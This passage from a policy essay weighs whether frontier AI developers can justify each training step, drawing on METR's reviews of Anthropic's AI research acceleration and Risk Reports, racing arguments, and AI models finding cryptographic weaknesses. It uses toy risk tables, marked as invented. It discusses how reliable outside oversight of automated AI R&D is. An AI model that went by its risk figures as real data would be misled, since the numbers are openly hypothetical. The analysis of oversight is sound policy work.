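METR had published its own assessment on November 5. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in computing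 power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The precaution is sensible if the evidence would help competitors, but the public then has to trust a forecast about models that do not yet exist.

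Evidence can also arrive too late for a step-by-step review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. He also notes that Anthropic warned in the October version of its S-1 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and added in the November version that this had already happened.

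The test is therefore better if it takes expectations into account. If it had to wait for the benchmarks, it would apply only after the research was done, much as a review before step three comes too late for the first two steps.

It is less clear what Anthropic must do once it meets the threshold. The policy calls for much stronger security, records of all critical AI development, and outside review of Risk Reports in some cases. Several of its duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of future models, it may have no current model covered by those duties. According to the filing, the company is still evaluating the implications. However Anthropic settles this, the policy includes no test of whether it could get most of the benefits from a slower program that used less AI in its own research.

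### Staying ahead, safety research and defense

Some benefits that developers claim for their next step exist only because companies are building general AI. Under the earlier test for claimed benefits, these cannot help justify the whole undertaking, but they may count in favor of one company's step if the danger would exist whatever that company did.

Staying ahead of less careful rivals is the clearest case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose business to rivals unless it succeeds at "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Losing business would hurt Anthropic and its investors, but that doesn't justify endangering anyone else. The relevant benefit is that a careful leader would prevent harm that a careless one would cause.

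That benefit depends on how the leader uses its lead. A company that is six months ahead could spend four of those months on safety work before its next release, which would benefit the public. But if it spends every month training the next model to stay six months ahead, it gains no time for caution. A company should therefore count only the precautions it expects to take as a benefit of its lead. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has a clear lead, but the promise applies only when no competitor will soon have a similar model, and companies in a close race will rarely be in that position.

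Safety research gives a single company a better argument for training a new model. Anthropic says that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do this research. Some failures may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers may need access to such a model to study them. But the necessity test requires comparing the new model with other ways of learning the same things. If researchers have studied the current model for only three months and still find new problems in it every week, another three months of study might teach them nearly as much as a larger model would, at less risk. A company could also get access to another company's model, as METR did. Training a new model for safety research passes the test only if it would teach researchers things they could not learn otherwise, and if those things are worth the added danger.

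Defense against AI-enabled attacks is harder to classify. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for such attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories expected more attacks as companies continued to build models that can be used for both defense and attack. The companies that sell the defense thus help create the need for it by advancing AI. Protection from these attacks does not count toward the case for AI development as a whole, just as protection from biological weapons that people could make only with AI's help does not. But a hospital deciding whether to use an existing model to fix its software can count that protection in full.

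### Would others have found the weaknesses?

The strongest recent example of defense comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had informed the US government. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods, and they plan to switch their own systems to newer post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

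Once the models existed, the case for testing them was very strong, because the tests did little harm and early warning gives defenders time to act. Whether the discovery also helps to justify training the models depends on who would otherwise have found the weaknesses, and when. The statement quotes no estimate of this, but it notes that American labs are not the only ones and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

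Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser because it suggests that the discovery did not depend on one brilliant or lucky team. But it also weakens either company's claim that its own model was needed, since OpenAI would probably have given the warning even if Anthropic had trained no such model. And because both companies used advanced AI, their success is little evidence that anyone would have found the weaknesses soon without it.

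Suppose the warning prevents 10 units of harm if attackers would otherwise have found the weaknesses before most systems had switched, and none if they would not have. The probabilities below are invented.

| Who might have refrained from building such models | Would someone else have given the warning? | Chance that attackers would have found the weaknesses in time | Harm averted that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
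| Anthropic alone | Yes, OpenAI | 60% | 0 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | No | 60% | 6 |
| All developers of general AI | No | 10% | 1 |

Anthropic alone gets no credit, because the benefit would have come about without it. The two companies together get the most, because attackers elsewhere would still have had powerful AI. The undertaking as a whole gets only 1 unit, because attackers would have been much less likely to make the discovery without general AI. If human mathematicians or spy agencies were close to the discovery, the 10 percent should be higher, and so should general AI's credit.

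The answer also depends on the switch to new cryptography, which had begun before these discoveries, mainly because future quantum computers could break the older methods. If nobody would otherwise have found the weaknesses until the switch was complete, early discovery prevented few attacks, except those on messages that someone had recorded earlier and could decode later. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since people are still choosing and testing the replacements.

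An earlier result supports him. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. Finding a flaw in a proposed method before anyone relies on it is useful even if no attacker has AI, so some of this benefit counts toward the whole undertaking. How much depends on how soon human experts would have found the flaw without AI.

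### Evidence and the power to stop

The best argument for judging the necessity of each step separately is that someone decides whether to take it. A chief executive can cancel a training run or restrict a release at short notice, using evidence that did not exist a year earlier. Before OpenAI trained Astra, it could only guess how good the model would be at hacking. Tests of the finished model gave the company a specific reason to keep some abilities from the public.

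Such evidence can make a first step worth taking even when the whole program, completed regardless of the evidence, would fail the necessity test. Suppose step one of the invented program also reveals how dangerous the other three steps are. Those steps are equally likely to carry no risk or a 1 percent risk each, so the average is still 0.5 percent per step. The developer can take step one, then finish the general system if the remaining steps carry no risk and switch to the specialized one if they do.

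| Plan | Risk imposed | Pandemic risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Build the specialized system | 0.2 | 2 |
| Take all four steps regardless | 2.0 | 3 |
| Take step one, then decide | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Taking all four steps regardless still fails. But taking step one and then deciding imposes 0.4 more points of risk than the specialized system and removes 0.5 more, so it passes. If we judged "building general AI" only as a whole, we could miss this plan, just as we would miss the option of pulling a lever once if we judged only whether to pull it until the trolley stopped.

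The plan works only if the tests are informative and the developer would act on bad results, and there is reason to doubt both. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Outside review exposed this weakness, which supports testing each step in public. But a company that kept its report private might have gone on relying on the survey.

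Stopping also becomes more expensive as a program grows. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with bills of that size has a strong reason to find its next model acceptable, just as the Forest Service had a strong reason to approve timber sales once it had built the road. The company may still respond to bad news, but a plan to "take one step and see" should account for the pressure to continue. If the developer would finish anyway, the plan should be judged by the figures for all four steps.

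The main argument against judging each training run, scale-up or deployment separately is that every step can pass the necessity test even if nobody should have started the program, because the alternatives a company lists never include alternatives to the whole program.

Better reviews could fix some of this. At each review, a developer could estimate the risk of every remaining step and reconsider the specialized alternative. But estimating that risk requires knowing how many steps remain, and developers have not agreed on what would count as finishing general AI. In the invented example, a developer that always believes it is two steps from the end will pass every review, because finishing always seems to add 0.8 points of risk and remove 1. After ten steps, it will have imposed almost 5 points of risk without removing any. If a developer has missed its last four finishing dates, a reviewer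 has good evidence that its next estimate is wrong too.
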